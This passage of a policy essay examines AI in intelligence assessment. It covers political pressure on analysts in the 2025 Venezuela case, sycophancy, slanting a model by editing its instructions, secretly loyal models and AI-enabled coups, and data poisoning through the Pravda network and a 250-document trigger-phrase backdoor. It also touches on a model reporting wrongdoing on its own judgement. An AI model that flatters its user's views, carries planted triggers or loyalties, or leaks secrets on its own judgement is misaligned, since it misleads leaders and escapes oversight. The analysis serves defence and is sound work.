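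The official position on who should be in charge is firm but general. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Five days later in Doha, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that Britain must work with China to ensure that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control", according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026).

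Burnham was talking mainly about AI that improves itself, and the statement doesn't mention intelligence assessment. Read literally, the first guardrail would even allow step 4, because an official who audits the system's papers could step in by switching it off. It would still be awkward for a prime minister to ask other leaders to keep people in control of AI while taking unsigned advice about war from a machine.

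The warning behind Burnham's statement is also relevant to the accreditation that the Turing Institute's researchers wanted. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Accreditors could still measure how often a system had been right in tests, but they couldn't promise a prime minister that it would behave the same way when that assurance was most wanted, in a crisis unlike any of the tests.

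Parliament's ability to check any of this is limited. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses and can see secret material, oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation as well as the agencies. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says that problems with staffing and governance had at times left it unable to carry out its statutory functions. The committee also ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved for the election in May 2024, just after the Turing study came out. Parliament didn't re-establish it until mid-December, so for more than six months there was no committee to ask how the assessment staff were using AI.

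### What a briefer adds to a document

Leaders often receive intelligence from a person as well as on paper. Suppose the prime minister has read that Country A is likely to blockade Country B's port, but that confidence in this judgement is low. The prime minister asks the briefer why. The briefer explains that all the evidence about the intentions of Country A's president came from one agent, who has been right twice about shipping but has never reported on the president, and that the navy's analyst thinks Country A is bluffing. All of this may be in the paper, but the briefer has helped the prime minister see within two minutes which part matters for the tankers.

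The prime minister also knows the briefer. After forty meetings, a leader has some idea whether the briefer says "likely" cautiously or too readily, and may remember that the briefer correctly dismissed a similar scare last spring. This knowledge is less reliable than it feels, because it rests on a few memorable cases and a leader can easily mistake a confident manner for a good record. Few leaders have ever seen a briefer's Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts.

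A briefer who says "I would move the tankers tonight" is also risking their professional standing, so a leader can reasonably take the advice more seriously. This has limits, since few of the people who were wrong about Iraq faced consequences. But the leader can at least see who is prepared to defend the judgement, and can call that person back if it proves wrong.

Intelligence chiefs tend to put the point in moral terms. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), the MI6 chief describes a profession built on trust "between human beings who share and keep confidences". In *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, a Cipher Brief article about Metreweli's first speech, a former CIA deputy director argues that AI can speed up analysis but cannot "assume responsibility for consequences". Their views are unsurprising, since both have spent their careers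 in services that run on personal relationships, but a leader who has to decide about the tankers may well share them.

### An AI that answers at any hour

De Neufville's point that AI can take follow-up questions at any time considerably weakens part of this argument. A briefer has limited knowledge and isn't always available. With a system that has access to the files, the prime minister could find out at three in the morning what the agent reported, when, and how it compares with the satellite images. The system could also help someone like the official who felt too ignorant to decide, because people will ask a machine basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask in front of colleagues.

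An AI system could answer some questions better than any human briefer. If the prime minister asks how much a judgement depends on one agent, a person can offer only an impression. The system could rerun the assessment repeatedly without that agent's reports and show how often the conclusion changed. Developers would have to build it to do this, because a model that only replies in conversation may misstate the reasons for its judgement.

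Ministers who question the system alone the night before a meeting may also arrive with slightly different versions of the assessment. When a briefer answers the prime minister in front of the defence secretary and the foreign secretary, all three hear the same words, and one of them may know that the answer is wrong. Using the system in the meeting would solve this, but would lose some of the advantage of having it available at any hour.

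Leaders may also be less frank with an AI system than with a human briefer. A good briefer learns from a leader's questions what the services should look into next, and keeps quiet about the rest. If an AI system logged every question, the logs could make its assessments easier to investigate, but they would also record what a prime minister was worried about and considering. A foreign spy would want that record, and a future inquiry might demand it.

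In principle, an AI system could have a much better-documented record than any briefer, because software can score every forecast the system makes. The officials in the Turing study's exercise wanted this kind of evidence. But suppliers replace models long before a record on real national questions can build up. Briefers also change jobs, but they keep their experience, and their former colleagues can say how well they performed.

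An AI model has nothing like a reputation at stake. A government can replace a model that makes mistakes, but it wouldn't want the model to adjust its assessments to avoid replacement, because that would make it a worse adviser. The supplier and the official who chose the system have reputations, but neither has staked theirs on a particular judgement about Country A.

A sensible leader might therefore let AI answer most of the questions but still want a person to vouch for the answers. If that person has to defend the assessment before the leader acts on it, the government isn't relying solely on AI, even if AI wrote every word. But a briefer who hasn't studied the evidence can only repeat what the AI wrote, and the leader will notice within two or three questions.

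### What allies need to know

Governments also act on assessments from other countries' services. The Intelligence and Security Committee says that almost every aspect of intelligence work relies on or benefits from international cooperation. It adds that partners often work under different legal and ethical constraints, and that British services haven't always been alert enough to these differences. Hughes and colleagues did not study intelligence that allies had produced with AI, but recommended it for future research.

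A service receiving a shared assessment is worse placed than the prime minister in the patrol-boat case. It usually doesn't know who the sources are, because services protect their agents even from friends, so it has to trust that the sender has checked them. If AI helped to write the assessment, the recipient would want to know which parts the AI produced, whether an analyst had tested the conclusions against the reports, and what the confidence level was based on. It would also need to know whom to ring. A foreign officer frankly warned the CIA about Curveball over lunch, and two services exchanging machine-written papers would not have that kind of conversation.

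Allies also need to know whether they are using the same model. Suppose Australian analysts start with even odds that Country A is planning a blockade. Washington and London then each send a warning, which each would be four times as likely to issue if A were planning a blockade as if it weren't. If the two warnings are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If both capitals gave the same reports to the same model, the second warning adds almost nothing, and the odds are about 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The Australian analysts can't tell which is the case unless Washington and London say how they produced their warnings.

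Australia has been in a similar position before. Most of its intelligence on Iraq's weapons came from the United States and Britain. Philip Flood, a former diplomat who investigated for the Australian government, concluded in 2004 that Australia had shared its allies' failure. But he also found that its Defence Intelligence Organisation had been more cautious than the Office of National Assessments, which advised the prime minister. Australian analysts could disagree about the allies' material because they judged it themselves instead of passing on the allies' conclusions.

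AI could make that kind of independence easier. A small service that can't spare ten analysts to re-examine an American assessment could run a different model on the underlying reports and see whether it reached the same conclusion. This would work only if the larger ally shared the reports as well as the finished paper, which it is more likely to do for a service whose officers it knows. Keast-Butler called Britain's intelligence partnership with the United States "fundamental for the security of both our nations", according to SecurityWeek, at a time when President Trump's foreign policy was straining relations between London and Washington. A government that replaced its analysts with a machine would be asking its allies to trust the machine, and they could respond by sharing less intelligence.

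## The 2025 Venezuela assessment and political pressure on analysts

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council. About a week earlier, her office had released a memorandum in which the Council contradicted President Trump's legal case for deporting Venezuelans. Each side accused the other of politicisation, or bending an assessment to suit a leader or policy. The dispute is relevant to one argument for AI that does not depend on its accuracy, namely that nobody can threaten to fire it.

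### What the Council judged

The Trump administration wanted to skip the usual hearings and deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison around 2007. It relied on the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. A gang isn't a country, so the administration needed to show that the gang was acting for Venezuela.

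Early in 2025, the White House asked the Council about this. In its first assessment, dated 26 February, the Council found that the Venezuelan government did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump nevertheless signed a proclamation declaring that the gang was waging "irregular warfare" against the United States at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The administration then sent several planeloads of people to a prison in El Salvador before courts blocked further use of the act.

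The second assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), is dated 7 April and is public except for some redacted passages. Its key judgement is that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang and is not directing the gang's movement to, or operations in, the United States. According to the Miami Herald, the Council based this partly on Venezuelan police actions that treated the gang as a threat. In 2023, for example, the government drove the gang out of its home prison, although the leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials. The Council also thought the gang's loose collection of local cells would be hard for anyone to command.

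The reasoning relied partly on an absence of evidence. NPR (2025) quotes the Council as writing that directing the gang would probably have taken extensive coordination and funding, and the agencies had found no sign of the messages and payments they would expect.

The FBI accepted the main judgement but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Its evidence came from interviews with detained migrants. Most other agencies didn't believe the migrants, because people in detention had reasons to incriminate Venezuela's government. The Council included the FBI's view, spent half a page explaining how analysts had weighed these sources, and listed evidence that would change its judgement, such as transfers of weapons to the gang.

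The assessment was careful work, but it could be wrong. Venezuelan opposition politicians have long claimed the opposite. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York to face criminal charges, so more evidence may still emerge.

### The requests to revise it

The New York Times revealed the first assessment on 20 March, and the Justice Department announced a criminal leak investigation the next day. On 24 March Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, emailed Michael Collins, the Council's acting chair, and others that they needed to "rethink" the assessment. In the email, which Reuters' *US official’s email on gang assessment sparks concern in intelligence agencies* quotes at length, Kent asked for a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding a country with migrants, including gang members, was a hostile act even if Venezuela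 wasn't specifically directing the gang, and that the search for direct links had obscured this.

Savage, Barnes and Haberman, reporters at The New York Times, describe a further exchange on 3 and 4 April. Kent asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. He wanted the text to say plainly that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and to cover the Biden administration's border policies. Collins accepted some edits but kept the conclusion, which contradicted the president's proclamation. Kent was reportedly happy with the revised assessment and ordered it declassified, which led to its release on 5 May after a request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

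CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* offers an innocent explanation for the request. Policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a judgement, a month had passed, and officials had been interviewing more detained migrants. Such a request becomes politicisation when it comes with pressure for a particular answer. Kent's defenders say he only wanted to show more of what the agencies knew.

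That explanation might fit the March email, but it is hard to reconcile with the April one, which gives protecting two politicians as the reason for rewriting. New interviews don't explain much either. The FBI had already dissented from the February assessment because it believed information that the other agencies didn't find credible, so those agencies had considered the opposing argument before Kent wrote.

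ODNI, which Gabbard ran, called Reuters' timeline "false and fabricated". Her deputy chief of staff said Gabbard had fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, because they had politicised intelligence, according to WORLD's *Gabbard fires top intel officials after accusing them of politicizing work*. Fox News' *Gabbard Fires ‘Deep State’ Heads of National Intelligence Council* cites whistleblowers who called the pair "radically opposed to Trump". ODNI gave no examples, AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025) reports. Some conservatives also thought the assessment was poor. The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* accuses the analysts of undermining the president's efforts to expel gang members.

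Collins and Langan-Riekhof may have disliked the president's policies, as civil servants often do. But even the FBI, whose view was closest to the administration's, agreed with their main judgement. Without an example of something they distorted, the charge against them is much weaker than the charge against Kent.

The president was entitled to reject the assessment and did so when he signed the proclamation. A leader can reject an independent assessment whether people or software produce it.

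### What has happened to the analysts since

Gabbard moved the Council from its offices at the CIA into her own organisation. In August 2025 she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising intelligence, leaking it or deliberately violating professional standards (Lord, 2025). One of them, who had served for 41 years, writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* (2026) that the news came in a post on X with no specific allegation. The writer thinks the aim was to frighten serving officials into silence.

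Gabbard's team also reportedly planned to use AI to find intelligence staff who opposed the president's agenda. Unnamed insiders told The Washington Post that the team wanted emails and chat logs from several agencies for AI tools to search (Marcus, *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails*). In a letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office (2025), members of Congress warned that this could lead to political screening of analysts. The administration attacked the story, and Gabbard later shut down the team.

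Gabbard left in June 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, temporarily replaced her after promising Trump he would fire more staff. By then ODNI had shrunk from about 2,000 people to about 1,300. Some 20 people had left the Council or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). The official who effectively led the Council was on administrative leave. By late July, ODNI had little more than half the staff it had when Trump returned to office.

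Many people outside the administration also thought ODNI was too big, including John Sipher, a former CIA officer who has argued for abolishing it. One source told CBS News that Pulte's first cuts were thoughtful and methodical (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). A smaller ODNI would not necessarily mean worse analysis, since the agencies it coordinates employ far more analysts. But losing the people who oversaw papers on Russia and China is hard to justify as a way to reduce bureaucracy.

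Jay Clayton, who took over in August 2026, has reversed some of this. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, reports that Clayton wants the office to return to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, writes that by November he was asking back some of the staff his predecessors had returned to their home agencies. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that the head of analysis has gained powers, but that ODNI's relations with the CIA and the White House remain tense.

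It is hard to tell how much all this has changed what analysts write, because outsiders can't count the assessments they soften. Curlee (2026), who spent 20 years as a CIA analyst, argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the firings are teaching officials that only silence will protect their jobs. But analysts evidently still write unwelcome assessments. Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* cites press reports that the agencies warned Trump about the risks of war with Iran, and kept producing assessments that complicated his claims after the war began.

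### Whether pressure would work on a model

CSIS describes several subtle ways to pressure an analyst. A superior can mock the analyst for missing something obvious, leave them out of a meeting, or hint that they might lose their job. These tactics don't work on an AI model, which has no career to protect and might revise its assessment more readily than a person when given good new evidence.

AI models have a different weakness, which researchers call sycophancy. They tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to prefer answers they agree with. Kent's email might have influenced a model simply by being in the conversation.

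Testers could measure an AI system's sycophancy before anyone relies on it, using the same kind of repeated runs that an inquiry could use after a failure. They would give the system the same evidence on the gang with two different notes, one saying that the White House hopes to find a link to Maduro and the other that it hopes to find none. If the system reports a link clearly more often with the first note, the developers can try to fix that. Nobody could have used this test to measure the effect of a fear of dismissal on a human analyst such as Collins.

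The test is useful only if the testers use the same model and instructions as the real system and don't work for the official who wants a particular answer. It also can't detect a bias that affects both versions equally.

### Two sentences in the instructions

An intelligence service that uses a language model gives it standing instructions about how to weigh evidence. Changing those instructions could alter a conclusion without any change in the evidence, and the arithmetic of the Venezuela case illustrates how this could happen.

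Suppose a system starts with a 30 per cent chance that Maduro directs the gang. The agencies have found no messages or payments. The system estimates that they would find nothing 20 per cent of the time if he were directing it, and 95 per cent of the time if he weren't. The chance that he is directing it then falls to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 8 per cent.

An aide now adds a sentence telling the system to assume that hostile governments hide such links well. The system changes its 20 per cent figure to 90, and the answer rises to about 29 per cent. The aide then adds a sentence telling it to treat detainees' statements as reliable. If those statements are four times as probable when Maduro is directing the gang as when he isn't, the answer becomes 62 per cent, or "likely" on the British scale.

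Both sentences have some basis, since hostile governments do hide things and the FBI believed the detainees. But the assumption that a hostile government must be hiding something also helped mislead American analysts about Iraq. A reader of the finished paper might never learn that someone had added that assumption.

Kent had to argue for his changes in writing with people who could refuse. Several of them saw the emails, and people who knew about the emails talked to reporters. The aide in this example needs only access to the system's instructions, and the system will apply the new sentences to every later paper without objecting. The supplier could also change the system's behaviour with an update. A log would record the aide's edit, but it helps only if someone outside the director's control reads it.

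### Refusing, resigning and reporting

Collins lost his job after keeping the assessment's conclusion. A developer could train a model to refuse an official's request to distort evidence, but the official could then switch to another model. The switch could look like routine maintenance and escape the national news coverage that Collins's dismissal received.

People who defend human analysts sometimes overstate how freely analysts speak out. A former official whom the White House dismissed in 2025 wrote in Lawfare that silence is a "rational response" to a job market in which speaking out can end a career. The Venezuela case became public because a few people took that risk, though many others presumably stayed silent.

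Software could do part of this job better. Congress could require the system to send the intelligence committees and an inspector general every change to its instructions, along with its judgements before and after the change, so no one would need the courage to report it. Public-records law covers documents regardless of who wrote them, so the foundation that obtained the April assessment could also have requested one written by AI.

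However, somebody has to build the notices in, and the executive branch has little reason to do it. The notices also wouldn't reveal a request that an official made by telephone, or a second system that the director hadn't told Congress about. Letting the model decide when to report wrongdoing would cover more cases, but the model might mistake a joke or a legitimate order for wrongdoing and reveal secrets. An intelligence service would therefore have good reason not to use such a model.

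### AI loyal to one leader

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a much more extreme version of this problem, in which a small group could seize power with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A leader who wants to break the law normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If AI does their work, the leader no longer needs them, so their refusal is no longer a check.

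Intelligence assessment is a small part of that cooperation, but a leader who claims emergency powers may need an official finding that there is an emergency. For example, Trump himself made the finding needed to invoke the Alien Enemies Act, and the Council's disagreement then caused him legal and political trouble. If AI had written the assessment under instructions to support the president's case, there might have been no disagreement to release.

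Davidson and colleagues distinguish open loyalty of this kind from secret loyalty, in which developers or intruders train a model to favour someone while it appears neutral. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* compares such a model to a human spy, except that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A secretly loyal assessment system could assess Venezuela accurately and slant only its papers on foreign interference in elections. The test with the two notes would miss this unless the testers chose that subject.

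Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, sharing advanced systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. For assessment, this could mean giving the congressional committees their own copy of the president's system, a rival supplier's model, and access to the same files. If 600 of 1,000 runs on the president's copy produced a finding that Maduro controlled the gang, compared with 80 on the committees' copy, someone would have to explain the difference. Getting the files would be the hard part, because presidents often refuse to share them. The White House withheld the president's daily briefs even from the Senate's Iraq inquiry.

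This means that a government can't make assessments independent just by removing analysts whose careers could suffer, because the people who control the AI system also have careers and politics. None of this shows that any current model is secretly loyal to a politician.

### What agencies, legislatures and leaders want

Agencies have selfish reasons to keep people in the process. Analysts bring budgets and influence, and an agency whose officers sign papers gets to attend the meetings where leaders discuss them. Agency heads also have reasons to automate. Four weeks after dismissing the Council's leaders, Gabbard told a technology conference that AI was helping her office deliver timely and objective intelligence, and that buying tools jointly for all the agencies could "save a lot of money", according to MeriTalk. A director who has cut hundreds of staff will find software that drafts papers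 very attractive. Clayton told senators in July 2026 that ODNI should be lean, like a company's board of directors, but he was soon trying to get staff back.

In a statement from his office, *Senate Intel Vice Chairman on Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize Intelligence* (2025), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Kent's request "a blatant attempt to politicize national security". To prove that charge, legislators want emails and witnesses who can answer questions about them under oath. But Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chair, has proposed limiting ODNI to 650 full-time employees. Members of a president's own party are also often less eager to hear from unhappy analysts, though that could change with the next election. The Washington Times (2026) reports that critics in both parties think a president can easily capture the office.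 A party that expects to lose the White House one day therefore has good reason not to leave its opponents an assessment system that one aide can rewrite.

A leader who distrusts analysts might well prefer AI, because analysts can leak, dissent and write memoirs. Trump has dismissed his agencies' analysis on subjects including Iran and North Korea, and blames a "deep state" for opposing him. But an honest model with the same files would probably have produced the same unwelcome assessment of Venezuela, and he could not have blamed it on officials left over from the Biden administration.

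A dishonest model would have a different drawback, because its assessments would persuade few judges or allies if everybody knew the White House controlled it. Kent could have written his own memorandum about the gang, but he wanted the Council's name on it because people believe the Council more than they believe a president's staff. A leader who wants political cover therefore has a reason to keep some respected people to sign assessments, but may not keep enough of them to check the contents.

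## False material planted for AI models to read

A president's aide can change an AI system's conclusions by editing its instructions. A foreign government, which normally has no access to those instructions, can instead publish material that the system will read. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for planting material in the text a model learns from or looks up so that its answers change. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages and have almost no human readers.

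### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified the network in February 2024. Its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes at least 193 related sites. The oldest dated from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added sites for occupied Ukrainian territory, and in 2023 they added five for Western countries. Those five published 152,464 articles in under three months. The operators copied all of these articles from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, using translation software.

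VIGINUM treated the sites as propaganda for the public. A year later, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that they were meant for machines to read. It counted 97 sites spread over 182 web addresses. The sites had no search function, and scrolling sometimes failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each.

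The Project called the suspected aim "LLM grooming", after large language models, and listed it as one of three possible motives. The operators might also want to saturate the internet, or to make claims seem true by repeating them in many places. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that people in Moscow have had the idea, but not that the network's operators are acting on it.

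The figure most often quoted for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. The Project counted 2,134 articles published by ten sites over 48 hours and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site produced more than half of those articles, so a different ten sites could have given a very different estimate. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

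### What chatbots did with it

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the testers presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. For example, they asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He had not done so, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

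Later audits used different methods. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions, working from Manchester and Bern. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims from a different source, a sanctioned Russian foundation created by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only subjects on which mainstream news outlets have published little or nothing.

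| Audit | Systems tested | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 (from InternetUA) | 5 | 3,000 | About one in six; another 31% used the claims without naming their origin |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 128 each | 70% and 71% |

Most of the spread between 5 and 71 per cent probably comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's figure also partly reflects how readily chatbots of that period accepted false claims of any kind. In an earlier NewsGuard test that wasn't limited to Russian propaganda, chatbots confirmed false claims in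 just over a quarter of 2,100 answers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Only 56 of the 450 answers in the March audit linked to the network's false stories.

Alyukov and colleagues think the better explanation is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. In their test, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, almost all of them answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim. The researchers call their study preliminary, but it is good evidence against the view that Russia has captured Western chatbots in general.

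It is much less reassuring for an intelligence service, because national assessments often depend on subjects that nobody else covers. Somebody who wanted to mislead a model would sensibly choose those subjects, and VIGINUM had already noticed that the French site topped Google's results only for unusual, specific searches. The only public report on repairs at Country A's naval base may be in a local newspaper that A's government controls. If the report is false, it matters little to the prime minister whether a spy planted it for a model to find or an editor printed what the navy told him.

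### From the web into the model

These audits mainly concern chatbots that search the web while answering. An operator who discovers a bad site can block it from later answers. False material that a model learned during training is harder to remove, because it is not stored in any single place in the model.

Some of the network's articles have reached a likely source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny part of the archive, which collects roughly two billion items a month.

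DFRLab's own tests showed that text in the archive doesn't always end up in a model. When DFRLab gave an older Meta model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. The same model reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from that site. DFRLab couldn't run the test on Pravda's articles because the network had published most of them after the model's training data ended.

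False material can also reach models indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, which may well be in the training data of developers who exclude Pravda's own sites.

A government that controls its own press may be able to bias AI models without planting false material for them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom, though that result is only a correlation. State media can make up much of the text available in a smaller language, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026)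 puts its share of Uyghur web data at up to 17.8 per cent. An AI-written assessment of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, could therefore favour Beijing even if nobody had tried to deceive the model.

### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison the model. If that were true, large models would be safer because they learn from more text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

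The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it clearly during training, without first adapting the models to a particular task.

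A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on every size of model tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). The number of documents also mattered much more than their share of the training data when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model which requests to refuse.

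DFRLab describes this as proof that 250 documents can "compromise the answers of even very large" models, which goes well beyond the experiment. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish would survive the extra training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Anthropic adds in its own account of the work that more complex behaviours may be harder to plant, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen what to put in it.

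Planting a belief is also very different from planting a reaction to a trigger phrase. The 250 documents gave the trigger phrase its only meaning in the training data. A false claim that Country A's president has no interest in a blockade would have to compete with everything else people have written about that president. The experiment doesn't measure how many documents it would take to plant such a claim.

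A hidden trigger in an AI assessment system, like a secret loyalty, could survive ordinary testing and take effect only when a certain phrase appeared in an intercept. Nobody has shown that this works on a real assessment system, but a government would have to take the possibility seriously before removing the people who read the papers.

### An adversary who wants the assessment to be wrong

False information harms medicine and journalism too, but in intelligence the subject of the assessment often has a strong reason to supply it. Country A's president, for example, wants the blockade to come as a surprise, so he or she will try to make Country B's services expect peace.

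Planted material weakens the argument that high accuracy in tests justifies full delegation. Suppose a system reads evidence correctly 97 per cent of the time. If its mistakes fall at random, most of them will concern minor matters. But an adversary who can find out which kinds of evidence the system misreads will supply that kind on the question that matters most, and the 97 per cent figure will not predict the system's accuracy on that question.

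Such weaknesses are easier to find in a widely used model, because an adversary can often test false stories on the same model. Suppose each draft of a story has a 2 per cent chance of moving the model's judgement of a blockade from "likely" to "unlikely". If the drafts succeed or fail independently, an adversary who tries 200 of them has a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. That story may still fail against the real system, which will have different instructions and secret files. But an adversary has no copy of a human analyst on which to run such tests. One successful story may also mislead every ally that uses the same model.

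Human analysts have fallen for large-scale deception. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies persuaded Germany that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. They invented most of an army group in south-east England, nominally under General Patton, and simulated it with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. British officers also controlled Germany's spies in Britain. The most important, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García, sent reports from 27 invented sub-agents. Three days after the landings he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

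Historians disagree about how much that message mattered, because German commanders already expected an attack at Calais. But the operation succeeded against experienced officers who had agents, intercepts and aerial photographs, so using human analysts doesn't guarantee protection against deception. The operation also depended on something like the rehearsals described above, because Allied codebreakers were reading German messages and could see which stories the enemy believed. Reading those messages took one of the largest intelligence efforts of the war, whereas testing false stories on a commercial AI model may require only a monthly subscription.

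### Defences and the people they need

One defence is to check where material comes from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. They also filtered out Russian-language pages on certain political subjects, because Russian law suppresses one side of the argument. GDI suggests that chatbots exclude sites on a constantly updated list. NewsGuard doubts that blocking sites is enough, because the network keeps opening new sites and the same false stories also appear in the outlets it copies.

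An intelligence service has to label doubtful sources rather than delete them, because propaganda is also evidence. If Country A's newspapers suddenly stop mentioning the shipping dispute, analysts need to know. Software could do most of the labelling. VIGINUM linked the Pravda sites through shared servers, page designs and icons, and an AI agent could probably make the same comparisons faster. The service would need people mainly for hard cases, such as a real newspaper that prints one planted story a year.

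Using separate models helps when they have different weaknesses. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, nearly all the links to Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot, while Google's Gemini was the most likely to support false claims. A service that compared several models would have noticed many of these errors. But GDI's two models, from different companies on different continents, repeated doubtful claims at almost the same rate when few other sources were available. Adding more models can't make up for missing sources. Software can compare the models' answers without human help, but if they all rely on the same newspaper, someone may have to visit the naval base to check.

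A service could also cut its system off from the internet and give it only the service's own secret files. The system could then no longer look up planted websites, though the underlying model would still have learned from the public web. It would also lose the open material that makes up much of the evidence in all-source analysis. Adversaries can also plant false material in the communications a service secretly intercepts. If Country A knows that Country B listens to its naval radio, it can transmit a false order restoring leave, just as the Allies transmitted the orders of an army that didn't exist.

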